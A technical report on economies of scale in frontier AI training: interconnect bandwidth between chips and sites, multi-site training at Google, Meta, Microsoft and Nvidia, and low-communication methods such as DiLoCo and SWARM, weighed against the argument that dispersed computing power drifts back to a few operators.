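# Economies of scale in frontier AI training and whether dispersed computing power drifts back to a few operators

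## Frontier training, three kinds of dispersal, and the argument that dispersal does not last

Economies of scale in frontier AI training are the savings that a very large operator makes on each unit of computing compared with a small one. Frontier training produces models at or near the best capability of their time, and the companies that do it use very large computing sites, which they own or rent from a handful of other companies. Observers usually explain this concentration by saying that training works better when fast links join the chips, and that large operators can get capital, electricity and operating skill more easily. Even so, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, attributes a significant minority of the world's AI chips to owners outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and China. People disagree about whether this dispersed computing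 power can matter to frontier capability, or whether it ends up rented to, sold to or coordinated by a few large operators.

### Training runs and how to measure them

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run finds useful values for the parameters. Chips pass a batch of data through the model, compare the output with the right answer, calculate how a small change in each parameter would reduce the error, adjust all the parameters, and repeat with the next batch. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, needed about 235,000 such updates, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

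Training a frontier model on one chip would take far too long, so developers divide the job among many. Under data parallelism, a common way to do this, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through a different share of the data. The groups then exchange and combine their updates, a step called synchronisation, before starting the next batch. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, an account of the company's newest data centres, explains that one slow part holds up the whole job because every other chip sits idle until the results arrive. The interconnect is the set of links that carry the data, from the wiring inside a rack to fibre between cities. A cluster is a set of chips that work together on one job, and a site is a single data centre campus.

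The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. A FLOP is one operation, such as an addition, on numbers with a fractional part. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, a model of standard design takes about two operations per parameter to produce its output and about four more to work out the corrections. Hence the rule of thumb:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

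In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips spread over three continents. The model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Regulations also set thresholds in FLOP. As Kumar and Manning note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the United States' AI Diffusion Framework set its threshold at 10²⁶.

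Analysts measure the speed of chips and clusters in FLOP per second. Epoch AI puts the theoretical training speed of Microsoft's Atlanta site at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that speed, the whole INTELLECT-1 run would take 200 seconds. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, multiples of the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for the links between chips, so a million H100-equivalents on one campus count the same as a million scattered across a million homes, even though nobody could use them in the same way.

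The stages of a training run also put different demands on the interconnect. In pre-training, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data, and its copies normally synchronise after every batch. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model produces many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. Software scores the attempts against one another, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Producing the attempts takes more chip time than calculating the update, and the chips that produce them can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can communicate much less often. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but the methods that follow it can now use significant amounts too.

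### Falling unit costs and the price of entry

An activity has economies of scale if the average cost of a unit falls as one operator produces more. The usual cause is a fixed cost. If an operator spends F before producing anything and c on each unit, the average cost of q units is F/q + c, which falls as q grows. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found this pattern in the business of selling AI models. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to each field of use is a smaller one, and running the model is cheap. In a hypothetical example, a developer that spends $1 billion on training and one cent on each answer has an average cost of $1.01 per answer over a billion answers and two cents over a hundred billion.

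That calculation is about finished models. For dispersed computing power, the relevant claim is that an hour of chip time costs a large operator less, for instance because it buys chips and electricity in bulk. The two are separate because a developer can spread its training costs over millions of customers without owning a data centre. When Epoch AI surveyed the field in early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of the computing power they used from cloud companies.

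Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which an operator's cost per unit stops falling noticeably. An entry threshold is the minimum one must spend to take part at all. Suppose a chip-hour costs $3 to an operator with 1,000 chips, $2 to one with 20,000, and still $2 to one with 500,000. The minimum efficient scale is then around 20,000 chips. If a frontier run needs 200,000 chips for three months, the operator with 20,000 cannot train a frontier model alone, even though its cost per chip-hour is as low as anyone's in the industry. Ten such operators could train one together if their chips worked well together. Pooling can therefore overcome an entry threshold, at least in principle, but a thousand owners who each pay $3 per chip-hour do not lower that to $2 merely by joining the same network.

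The threshold has risen quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing behind Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) puts the all-in cost of a new frontier model in the billions, though this covers more than the computing for one run. As the required spending grows, a market of a given size can support fewer firms. Korinek and Vipra see this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they add that the market is growing too and leave open which will grow faster. Newcomers with enough money can still enter. Korinek and Vipra point to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and which had a model in the top three of a public ranking 17 months later.

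### Locations, owners and controllers

"Distributed compute" can mean that the chips are in many places, that they belong to many owners, or that many parties decide what they do. Writers often confuse these meanings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes using "distributed" for runs that a central entity coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for runs on chips that a community contributes, with no central coordinator. The paper also includes a grid of locations against contributing parties, with only a question mark in the square for many parties at one location. The table below uses ownership instead of contribution, and real cases then fill all four squares.

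| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| **One site** | Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio | A data centre that belongs to a joint venture, such as Meta's planned Hyperion |
| **Many sites** | Microsoft's linked Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta | Three public supercomputers that trained one small model; INTELLECT-1 |

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports that at Prometheus, Meta runs hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings as a single machine, and trained its Muse models there. Microsoft built its second Fairwater site several states away from the first because it could not find enough land and power in one place, and connected the two with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same job. A company that cannot get 10 gigawatts of electricity at one location could, according to Epoch AI, split a training run across ten one-gigawatt sites, though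 one owner would still control them all.

The joint ventures show the reverse. Outside investors or a property developer may own part of a site, as they do at some of xAI's data centres, but the chips are in one place and typically serve a single AI company. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an example of the remaining combination, in which both ownership and location are dispersed. The run trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters, very small by current standards, on LUMI in Finland, Snellius in the Netherlands and Frontier in the United States, all of which are publicly owned. The researchers used several machines because academic groups cannot get enough time on any one of them to train a language model.

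The owner of a chip does not necessarily control how it is used. When an owner leases out chips, the tenant decides what runs on them. In a pooled network, where many independent owners train one model together over the internet, each owner may be free to disconnect, but whoever runs the coordinating software decides what everyone trains. Kryś and colleagues distinguish algorithmic centralisation, in which all updates pass through one server, from operational centralisation, in which an organisation assigns the work and monitors the chips. In mid-2025 they knew of no fully decentralised training protocol. In the run on the three supercomputers, a machine that joins must adopt the common model and schedule, but each centre can withdraw without ruining the job because the system allows any number of machines to be connected, including none.

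### Why anyone wants dispersal to last

The main argument for dispersed ownership concerns the balance of power. If no single actor holds all the computing power, none can command frontier AI alone. Konwinski connects this with the distrust of concentrated authority on which democracies rest. The founders of Gonka, a pooled network for running finished models, argue in Fortune (2026) that an open network can limit what the biggest cloud companies extract from everyone else without beating them, though the founders have an interest in saying so. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, imagine an extreme version in which each citizen owns some productive equipment and holds a switch that can stop it, much as workers can withhold their labour in a strike. Access to AI would not give people that kind of power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg also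 calls balance of power the foundation of safety, but he wants to spread the use of superintelligence, AI beyond human ability, and not the ownership of the machines. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, objects that everyone would then depend on the few companies that control computing power, with four firms reportedly owning more than 70% of it.

### The argument against lasting dispersal

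Sceptics reply that dispersal will not hold. Their reasoning, put together from several strands, has five premises:

1. Chips train better on fast shared links.
2. Only very large operators can build and run such capacity cheaply, or at all.
3. Small owners cannot pool enough computing power to match them.
4. Small holdings are therefore worth more rented or sold to large operators, and drift to them.
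5. Computing power well below the frontier has no bearing on who holds frontier capability.

Therefore dispersed ownership is no lasting check on anyone's command of frontier AI.

Premise 1 is an engineering claim about where training happens, not who owns the hardware. Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* gives it an extreme form, in which a frontier run happens in one place and would effectively not run at all over the public internet. The argument only needs separation to be a real disadvantage, so it can accommodate Google's disclosure, noted in *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026), that it trained Gemini across several data centres. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) expresses the opposite hope, that networks of small actors can train capable models if developers can break training into pieces that consumer hardware can handle. The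 sections on interconnect bandwidth and on training with little communication test this premise.

Premise 2 moves from where computing power is located to who owns it. It could hold even if the distance between sites made no difference to training, because someone would still have to finance, power and run them. This report covers electricity, capital and operating expertise in separate sections because an operator might need to be very large to secure one of them but not the others.

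Premise 3 depends on how much computing power independent owners have pooled so far and how fast the total is growing, which the section on pooled computing power examines. Kryś and colleagues point out that the largest operators can quickly adopt any innovation in decentralised training that gives them an advantage, so better methods do not help only small owners.

"Reconcentration" here means the drift described in premise 4, in which dispersed computing power returns to a few operators by sale, by lease, or through control of the system that coordinates it. The premise assumes that owners are free to sell or lease their chips to the highest bidder. A government that reserves a supercomputer for its scientists does not do this, and some of the schemes that Trammell and Ho survey would restrict the sale of assets given to citizens. The section on how dispersed computing power comes under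 the control of large operators covers what owners have done in practice.

The argument needs premise 5 because some chips will presumably stay with small owners whatever the market offers, and those chips might be enough to matter. Epoch AI doubts that pooled networks will reach frontier scale this decade, but still expects their models not to trail very far behind. The section on how much computing power it takes to matter at the frontier covers whether such models would change who holds frontier capability.

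Even if all five premises describe the market correctly, the conclusion that dispersal does not last assumes that the rules under which owners sell, lease and pool computing power stay the same. Laws, contracts or technical locks might keep ownership dispersed where prices would not. The section on arrangements for keeping ownership dispersed considers whether any could work at frontier scale.

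## Interconnect bandwidth: why chips are placed together, and what it costs to separate them

Premise 1 is that chips train better on fast shared links. The required link speed depends on how a developer divides the work among the chips. Some methods exchange data hundreds of times for each update to the model, whereas data parallelism does so only once.

### How developers divide a model among chips

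A language model is a stack of layers, around a hundred in a large model. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by tables of parameters, called matrices, and passes the results to the next layer. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four main ways to spread this work over many chips, and large runs combine several of them.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among several chips. After every one or two multiplications, the chips have to combine their partial results before any can continue. In Epoch AI's example, a model with 120 layers needs 480 exchanges per update, two per layer when the chips calculate the output and two more when they work out the corrections. If each exchange takes 9 microseconds, as Epoch AI assumes for chips close together, all 480 take about 4 milliseconds. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between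 Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 km apart. At one round trip per exchange, the same 480 exchanges would take 10 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. Developers therefore use tensor parallelism only over short, very fast links, such as those inside a rack.

Expert parallelism also requires chips to exchange data in every layer. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters ("experts") and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek v3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which saves a lot of arithmetic. But as Nvidia points out, the experts sit on different chips, so the chips must constantly send tokens to experts on other chips and collect the results.

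Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few successive layers, like stations on an assembly line. Groups exchange data far less often, because data pass between them only where one set of layers ends and the next begins. But the last group is idle until the first results reach it. Developers reduce this idle time by cutting each batch into small pieces that follow one another down the line.

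In data parallelism, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and communicates only once per batch, when it sends a gradient containing one correction for every parameter. The gradient is large, but its size does not depend on how many tokens the group has processed. A bigger batch therefore means more calculation per exchange, so a delay of a few milliseconds matters less. Nvidia recommends both data and pipeline parallelism for links between data centres, although its own long-distance test used data parallelism between the sites.

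Developers can nest these methods. The developers of Falcon-180B, a 180-billion-parameter model, used 4,096 chips arranged as 64 copies of the model, each divided into 8 pipeline stages of 8 chips. They could in principle have moved half of the copies to another city without lengthening any link inside a copy. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a nested system at Meta. A cluster of more than 100,000 chips inevitably fills several buildings, so Meta's engineers keep each copy's chips in one building and use data parallelism between buildings.

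### Link speeds and synchronisation time

Link speeds fall steeply outside the data centre, unless someone pays for dedicated fibre. In the table below, the speeds inside a site come from Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), which describes its Fairwater data centres, and the speed between regions comes from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). WhiteFiber, a far smaller company than Microsoft or Meta, connects two data centres that are 83 km apart. Lagonsin's *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (2026) reports that the link uses 12 strands of dark fibre, which is cable that a telecoms company has laid but that customers equip themselves. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), by WhiteFiber's storage supplier WEKA, gives the link's capacity. The figures for the undersea cable and the business connection come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*,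 and the figure for home internet comes from Epoch AI's study of training over the internet.

The last column shows how long it takes to send one gradient for DeepSeek v3, with 32 bits for each of its 671 billion parameters. Gbps, Tbps and Pbps stand for billions, trillions and quadrillions of bits per second.

| Link | Capacity | What shares it | Time to send the gradient once |
|---|---|---|---|
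| Inside a rack of 72 chips | 14.4 Tbps | One chip | 1.5 seconds |
| Between racks at one site | 800 Gbps | One chip | 27 seconds |
| Between two Meta data centre regions | 16–48 Pbps | All traffic between the regions | About 1 millisecond |
| WhiteFiber's 83 km link | 136 Tbps | Both sites | 0.16 seconds |
| MAREA cable across the Atlantic | 200 Tbps | All users of the cable | 0.11 seconds |
| Business internet connection | 10 Gbps | One site | 36 minutes |
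| Home internet, upload | 60 Mbps | One household | 4 days |

The speeds inside a site are for a single chip. Thousands of chips can each send a different part of the gradient at the same time, so a whole site synchronises much faster than the first two rows suggest.

The general formula is:

synchronisation time = bits sent ÷ bandwidth + delay

The delay is mostly the time light takes to travel through the fibre, about 5 microseconds per kilometre. An operator can raise the bandwidth by using more strands of fibre, but the delay can't fall below the light's travel time. Hollow-core fibre shortens that time somewhat, because light moves faster through air than through glass.

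Epoch AI applied this formula to a hypothetical run in which people train DeepSeek v3 at home by plain data parallelism. For each update, each participant uploads a gradient and downloads the combined result, which moves 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits, or about 43 trillion bits. At 60 million bits per second, that takes about eight days, so the delay of a fraction of a second is negligible. DeepSeek v3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which means about 235,000 updates. At eight days each, they would take about 5,000 years.

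A 100-day run, by contrast, allows about 37 seconds for each of the 235,000 updates. Keeping synchronisation below 5% of that time would require a link of about 23 Tbps, nearly 400,000 times the speed of the home connection. WhiteFiber's link has almost six times that capacity. Two sites connected by a fairly small company therefore have enough bandwidth between them to train a model of DeepSeek v3's size.

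Developers can also send less data. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated 1,000 km of fibre and found that cutting each number in an update from 16 bits to 5 tripled the rate of updates. Methods such as DiLoCo, covered in the next section, reduce the number of synchronisations instead.

### Epoch AI's design for a ten-gigawatt run

Epoch AI has also worked out what it would take to train a much larger model over long distances. Its hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts, which it expected the largest training clusters to need by the end of the decade. The design places data centres beside 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States, and connects the data centres in a ring with 4,800 km of fibre.

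The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips. At 30% of their theoretical speed, those chips would perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times as many as xAI's training run for Grok 4, the largest Epoch AI knew of at the time. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion used for each token, and would be trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI assumed pure pre-training to test the hardest case. Much of the work in a real run of that size would go into reinforcement learning and generating data, which are easier to spread across sites.

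How often the sites must synchronise depends on the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, but above the critical size, extra data hardly improve the estimate. Epoch AI extrapolated a critical size of 1.1 billion tokens from experiments in which it grew roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. The run would then need about 1.8 million updates (2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens), or one about every 4.8 seconds over 100 days.

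Epoch AI allowed about 5% of that time, or a quarter of a second, for synchronisation. The sites would pass pieces of the gradient around the ring in both directions, each adding its own values. Each link would carry about one number per parameter, or 72 trillion 16-bit numbers, which come to about 1.15 quadrillion bits. At 6 Pbps, sending them takes about 190 milliseconds. Light needs another 24 milliseconds to cover 4,800 km, so Epoch AI puts each synchronisation at about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every synchronisation, the run would take less than five extra days. The chips can also keep working, sending the gradients for the last layers while they calculate those for the earlier ones.

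Most of the network's cost is for underground installation, at about $53,000 per kilometre. The fibre itself adds $6,700 per kilometre, bringing the total for laying the network to roughly $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites cost another $120 million. The combined $410 million is about 0.5% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for constructing the data centres, which excludes a further $150 billion for the racks.

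Epoch AI priced the switches but not the transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back. Each link in the design has 120 pairs of fibres with 64 channels per pair, and every channel needs a transceiver at each end, so the ring would need about 350,000. At a hypothetical $10,000 each, they would cost $3.5 billion, far more than the rest of the network but only about 1.5% of the $240 billion for buildings and racks.

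The assumption about batch size makes a bigger difference. A formula from Zhang and colleagues (2024), which Epoch AI quotes in its work on data movement, gives a critical batch of about 280 million tokens for the same training data. Each update would then take only 1.2 seconds, so a 220-millisecond synchronisation would lengthen the run by 18% unless the chips kept calculating during it. Tripling the bandwidth to 18 Pbps would reduce the slowdown to about 7%. Meta's links between regions already carry that much at the upper end of their range.

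Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus where they can get one. Long links add points of failure and complicate the software, and fibre that crosses state lines needs many permits. A single campus is also a safer choice if future training methods need more communication. But for runs above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to link several sites, mainly because so few places can supply that much electricity.

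### Multi-site training over dedicated fibre

Google has trained models across several sites since the first version of Gemini. It kept each copy of the model within a group of 4,096 of its own chips and used data parallelism between groups. It split the Gemini 2.5 run among an estimated two to four nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes four Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and the fourth about 50 miles away. Light covers 50 miles of fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, so delay is a minor problem at that distance.

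Nvidia tested a longer link by training a model with 340 billion parameters. With all 3,072 chips in Chicago, training ran at 51% of the chips' theoretical speed. This fell to 49% when half of the chips were in Ashburn, which was still over 96% of the single-site throughput. The chips at each site first added up their gradients, so only each site's total had to travel between the cities. The software also split this traffic into chunks and sent them while the chips were calculating.

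The test shows that a distance of 1,000 km need not slow training much, but it used 3,072 chips, a small fraction of a frontier cluster. A cluster 100 times as large would finish the same batch much sooner, so a 21-millisecond round trip would take up a larger share of the time. To keep that share small, the developer would have to use bigger batches, which again raises the question of how large a batch can usefully be. Nvidia also sells the chips and networking equipment for such systems, and there is little independent evidence. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), which simulates pairs of data centres up to 1,000 km apart, states that nobody had systematically studied how fibre delay affects training efficiency.

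Microsoft has built a permanent network over a similar distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Microsoft has dedicated 120,000 miles of fibre to its AI network, combining new cable with cable it bought years ago. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that the first Wisconsin data centre was complete by June 2026. Neither of Microsoft's two announcements names a model trained across both sites.

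Meta provides the clearest new case of 2026. Lee and colleagues report that the company trained Muse Wonder, its newest frontier model, on the first phase of its Prometheus cluster, and that it plans to expand the cluster to about a million chips. Bandwidth is scarcer between the cluster's buildings than inside them. In Meta's network, the chips in a building can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links out of the building can carry. These links are sufficient because only the traffic between copies of the model has to leave the building.

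Singh, an engineering fellow at Google, also writes that training has outgrown the power and space of a single data centre, and Google Cloud says its new Virgo network can extend across several. But one site has been enough for some recent frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at its site in Abilene, Texas, according to its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. Reddy, writing in November 2026, still describes training in one data centre as normal practice. Frontier developers have shown that they can train across buildings and nearby sites, but for distances like that from Wisconsin to Atlanta, the best published measurement is still Nvidia's much smaller test.

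Reinforcement learning is easier to split between sites, because the chips that produce attempts at tasks need only an occasional fresh copy of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes an experiment with the training chips in one data centre and the chips producing attempts in another, with a 200 Gbps connection for each machine. In the standard set-up, one training step took 68 seconds, partly because chips sat idle until new parameters arrived. The researchers then sent the parameters over the long link to only one group of chips, and the other groups copied them from there over fast local links in less than half a second. This cut the step to 60 seconds.

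### Limits on data movement in very large runs

Moving data would become a problem at some scale even if all the chips were in one building. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that developers could not efficiently use more than about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month training run with the hardware and methods of the time, which is 40 times the size of the Grok 4 run.

To complete a larger run in the same three months, a developer has to use more chips, and each chip then works on smaller pieces of the matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations, while the chip moves about 3d² numbers to and from its memory. If d halves, the arithmetic falls to an eighth but the data movement falls only to a quarter. With small enough pieces, the chip spends more time moving numbers than multiplying them. Faster arithmetic can even reduce the maximum size of a run. Epoch AI found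 a lower maximum for the H100 than for the A100, the chip it replaced, because the H100's memory and links had not improved as much as its arithmetic.

A developer with enough money could exceed this limit by wasting chip time. Epoch AI also calculated a harder limit, the latency wall, which comes from the delay in each exchange. Suppose a model has N parameters and learns from 20N tokens, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of computing. With B tokens in a batch, the run needs 20N/B updates, so a run that lasts a time t leaves tB/20N for each. The exchanges in tensor parallelism take at least 4 × layers × delay per update. The largest possible model is the one for which these two times are equal:

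N = t × B ÷ (80 × layers × delay)

For a three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds, N is about 400 trillion parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Data parallelism between distant sites does not lower this figure, because the 9-microsecond delay applies to exchanges within a copy of the model.

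Both limits rise if developers can use larger batches. Epoch AI originally assumed that batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, but Zhang and colleagues found that it could grow faster. With their formula, efficiency starts to fall at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 150 times the original estimate of 2 × 10²⁸.

The ten-gigawatt design, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, exceeds the original limit but not the revised one. This doesn't show which limit is right, because Epoch AI assumed that developers had solved the problem of coordinating chips within each site. Epoch AI notes that little solid research on critical batch sizes has been published, and suspects that the leading developers have better unpublished figures. If the revised limit holds, data movement will not stop frontier runs from growing for some years.

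### Why distance costs a large owner less

Laying a cable costs about the same however many chips it serves. Epoch AI's network costs about $110 per chip, while each chip's share of a rack costs about $42,000. An operator with 10,000 chips who laid 1,000 km of cable at the same price per kilometre would spend about $53 million on installation alone, or $5,300 per chip. This economy of scale depends on how many chips an owner has, not on whether they are all in one place. Smaller operators can reduce the difference by using other companies' fibre, as WhiteFiber does, but only if someone has already laid cable between the sites they need to connect.

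Premise 1 is therefore correct about the chips that share one copy of a model, which need the links of a rack or a building. An operator can buy enough bandwidth to connect copies hundreds of kilometres apart for a small fraction of what the chips cost. Bandwidth therefore favours a single rich owner more than it favours a single site. Independent owners could in principle rent dedicated fibre together, since the synchronisation time is the same whoever owns the chips. Owners with only ordinary internet connections cannot train a large model by plain data parallelism, and must find a way to send far less data.

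## Training with little communication between sites

Owners without dedicated fibre have to exchange updates less often or make each update smaller. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) let each group of chips train its own copy of the model for hundreds of batches between exchanges with the other groups. Much of the later work on training over slow links builds on their method, *DiLoCo* (short for "distributed low-communication").

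### One round of DiLoCo

DiLoCo needs fast links within each group of chips but not between groups. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts the round with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the data for H batches. These are the inner steps, and the groups exchange nothing while they take them.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the starting ones and sends the difference, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
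4. An outer optimiser turns the differences into a single change to θ, and every group receives the new θ.

An optimiser is the rule that turns corrections into changes to the parameters. Inside each group, DiLoCo uses AdamW, the usual choice for language models. For the outer step, Douillard and colleagues got the best results from Nesterov momentum, which also takes account of the changes in earlier rounds. With M groups, the update is:

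Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M

v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

Here v is a running total of the average differences, μ sets how quickly the old ones fade, and η sets the size of the outer step. Charles, Teston and colleagues used μ = 0.9 and tried η between 0.2 and 1 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two groups finish the first round with 0.90 and 0.94. The differences, 0.10 and 0.06, average 0.08, so plain averaging would set the parameter to 0.92. With μ = 0.9 and η = 0.6, the parameter instead falls by 0.6 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.091, to 0.909. If the groups keep moving the parameter in the same direction, v grows and the outer steps get longer. Douillard and colleagues also tried the version without momentum, which performed poorly.

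The DiLoCo experiments used small models, with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight groups of processors continued training a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps and exchanged updates every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism, which used the same amount of computing and data but communicated 500 times as often. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token, so lower is better.

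Longer rounds made the model somewhat worse, with perplexity 2.9% higher at 1,000 steps per round than at 50. Differences between the groups' data mattered less. In most of the tests each group had a different kind of text, as independent owners with their own data might, and the final model was about as good as when all groups drew on the same mixture.

### The saving on a slow connection

If several groups, each with a 1 Gbps connection, train a 70-billion-parameter model using plain data parallelism with 32-bit numbers, each group sends 70 billion × 32 bits, or 2.24 trillion bits, after every batch. That takes about 2,240 seconds, so if each batch takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips would wait about 37 minutes between batches.

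If the groups synchronise every 100 steps and send 4 bits per parameter, each exchange is 280 billion bits and takes 280 seconds, after 1,000 seconds of training. Chips that stop during the exchange are busy 78% of the time. They can avoid this idle time by training while the data travel. The combined result also has to come back, so the exchange takes 560 seconds on a connection that cannot send and receive at once. That still fits within the 1,000 seconds of training.

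Exchanging data less often accounts for a factor of 100 in this saving, and sending each number in fewer bits accounts for a factor of 8. Neither reduces the memory that a group needs. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter in addition to the parameter itself, which makes 210 billion numbers for this model. At 32 bits each, they take up 840 gigabytes, which requires at least eleven H100 chips. A group in this example is therefore a small cluster with its own fast links, which a single household could not provide.

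### Ways to send less, and what they cost in quality

DiLoCo as first published sends nothing for most of a round and then everything at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them at different times. In the 70-billion-parameter example, groups could send one hundredth of the model after each step, which would take 2.8 of every 10 seconds. The groups keep training during the exchange and apply the combined result a few steps late. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that a short delay hardly changes the quality of the model. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes another way to avoid waiting for the exchange, in which groups start the next round before the average from the last one arrives.

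Quantisation means rounding each number so that it takes fewer bits. Decoupled DiLoCo, also from Google, tested its effect on a model with 2 billion parameters. Reducing the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss, the error that training tries to minimise, by only 0.09%. The average score on text tests slipped from 55.4 to 55.3, though the average on image tests fell from 36.6 to 34.4. At 2 bits, the loss rose by 32% and the image score fell to 5.3. Simple rounding seems to reach its limit somewhere between 2 and 4 bits, at least for a model of this size.

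With sparsification, each group leaves most of the numbers out of its update and sends only the largest changes or a random selection. On its own, this would ignore parameters that need many small changes in the same direction, so developers add error feedback, in which each group stores what it did not send and adds it to the next update. If a parameter needs a change of 0.2 in every round and the threshold for sending is 0.5, the group sends nothing in the first two rounds and 0.6 in the third.

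SparseLoCo combines sparsification, error feedback and quantisation with DiLoCo, and Covenant AI has used it to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Epoch AI assumes that each group sends 4-bit numbers for a quarter of the parameters, which would cut the 280-second exchange in the example to 70 seconds. The saving is smaller if each group picks its own largest changes, because it must also send their positions. Marking these in a simple map with one bit per parameter would take another 70 seconds.

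Few tests combine these methods, but INTELLECT-1 provides a rough check on two of them. Its developers synchronised every 100 steps and sent 8-bit updates. From its published test results, Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained conventionally at around the same time with a similar amount of computing. The two models differ in data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DiLoCo, but it suggests that DiLoCo did not severely reduce the model's capability.

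The groups in the INTELLECT-1 run alternated between about 38 minutes of training and 7 minutes of synchronising. Epoch AI estimates that smaller updates would allow a model eight times as large over the same connections, and that streaming the updates would double the size again. Training compute grows with roughly the square of model size, because larger models also need more data, so the two changes would multiply it by about 64 and 4 respectively. That would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, about a thirtieth of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4.

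### Splitting the layers across slow links

A model too large for any participant's machine has to be split across several. SWARM, which Ryabinin and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a form of pipeline parallelism designed for unreliable computers on slow connections. Each computer runs some of the model's layers and passes its results to any available computer that runs the next ones. Consumer graphics cards can therefore help train such models.

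Traffic depends on the number of tokens and the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. Doubling the width doubles the data the computers must send but roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each layer. Larger models therefore spend a smaller share of their time communicating, an effect the SWARM paper calls the square-cube law.

The traffic is still heavy. A model 8,192 numbers wide sends about 131,000 bits per token at 16 bits per number, so a 1 Gbps link can carry about 7,600 tokens per second. At that rate, one pipeline would take about four years to process a trillion tokens. Running many pipelines in parallel would shorten this, but each needs its own links and copy of the model, and the copies must synchronise.

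The startup Pluralis Research has developed Protocol Models, which cut the traffic between layers by up to 100 times by confining it to a small set of directions. With a 100-fold reduction, the pipeline in the example would need about 15 days for its trillion tokens. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way and a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a network of volunteers.

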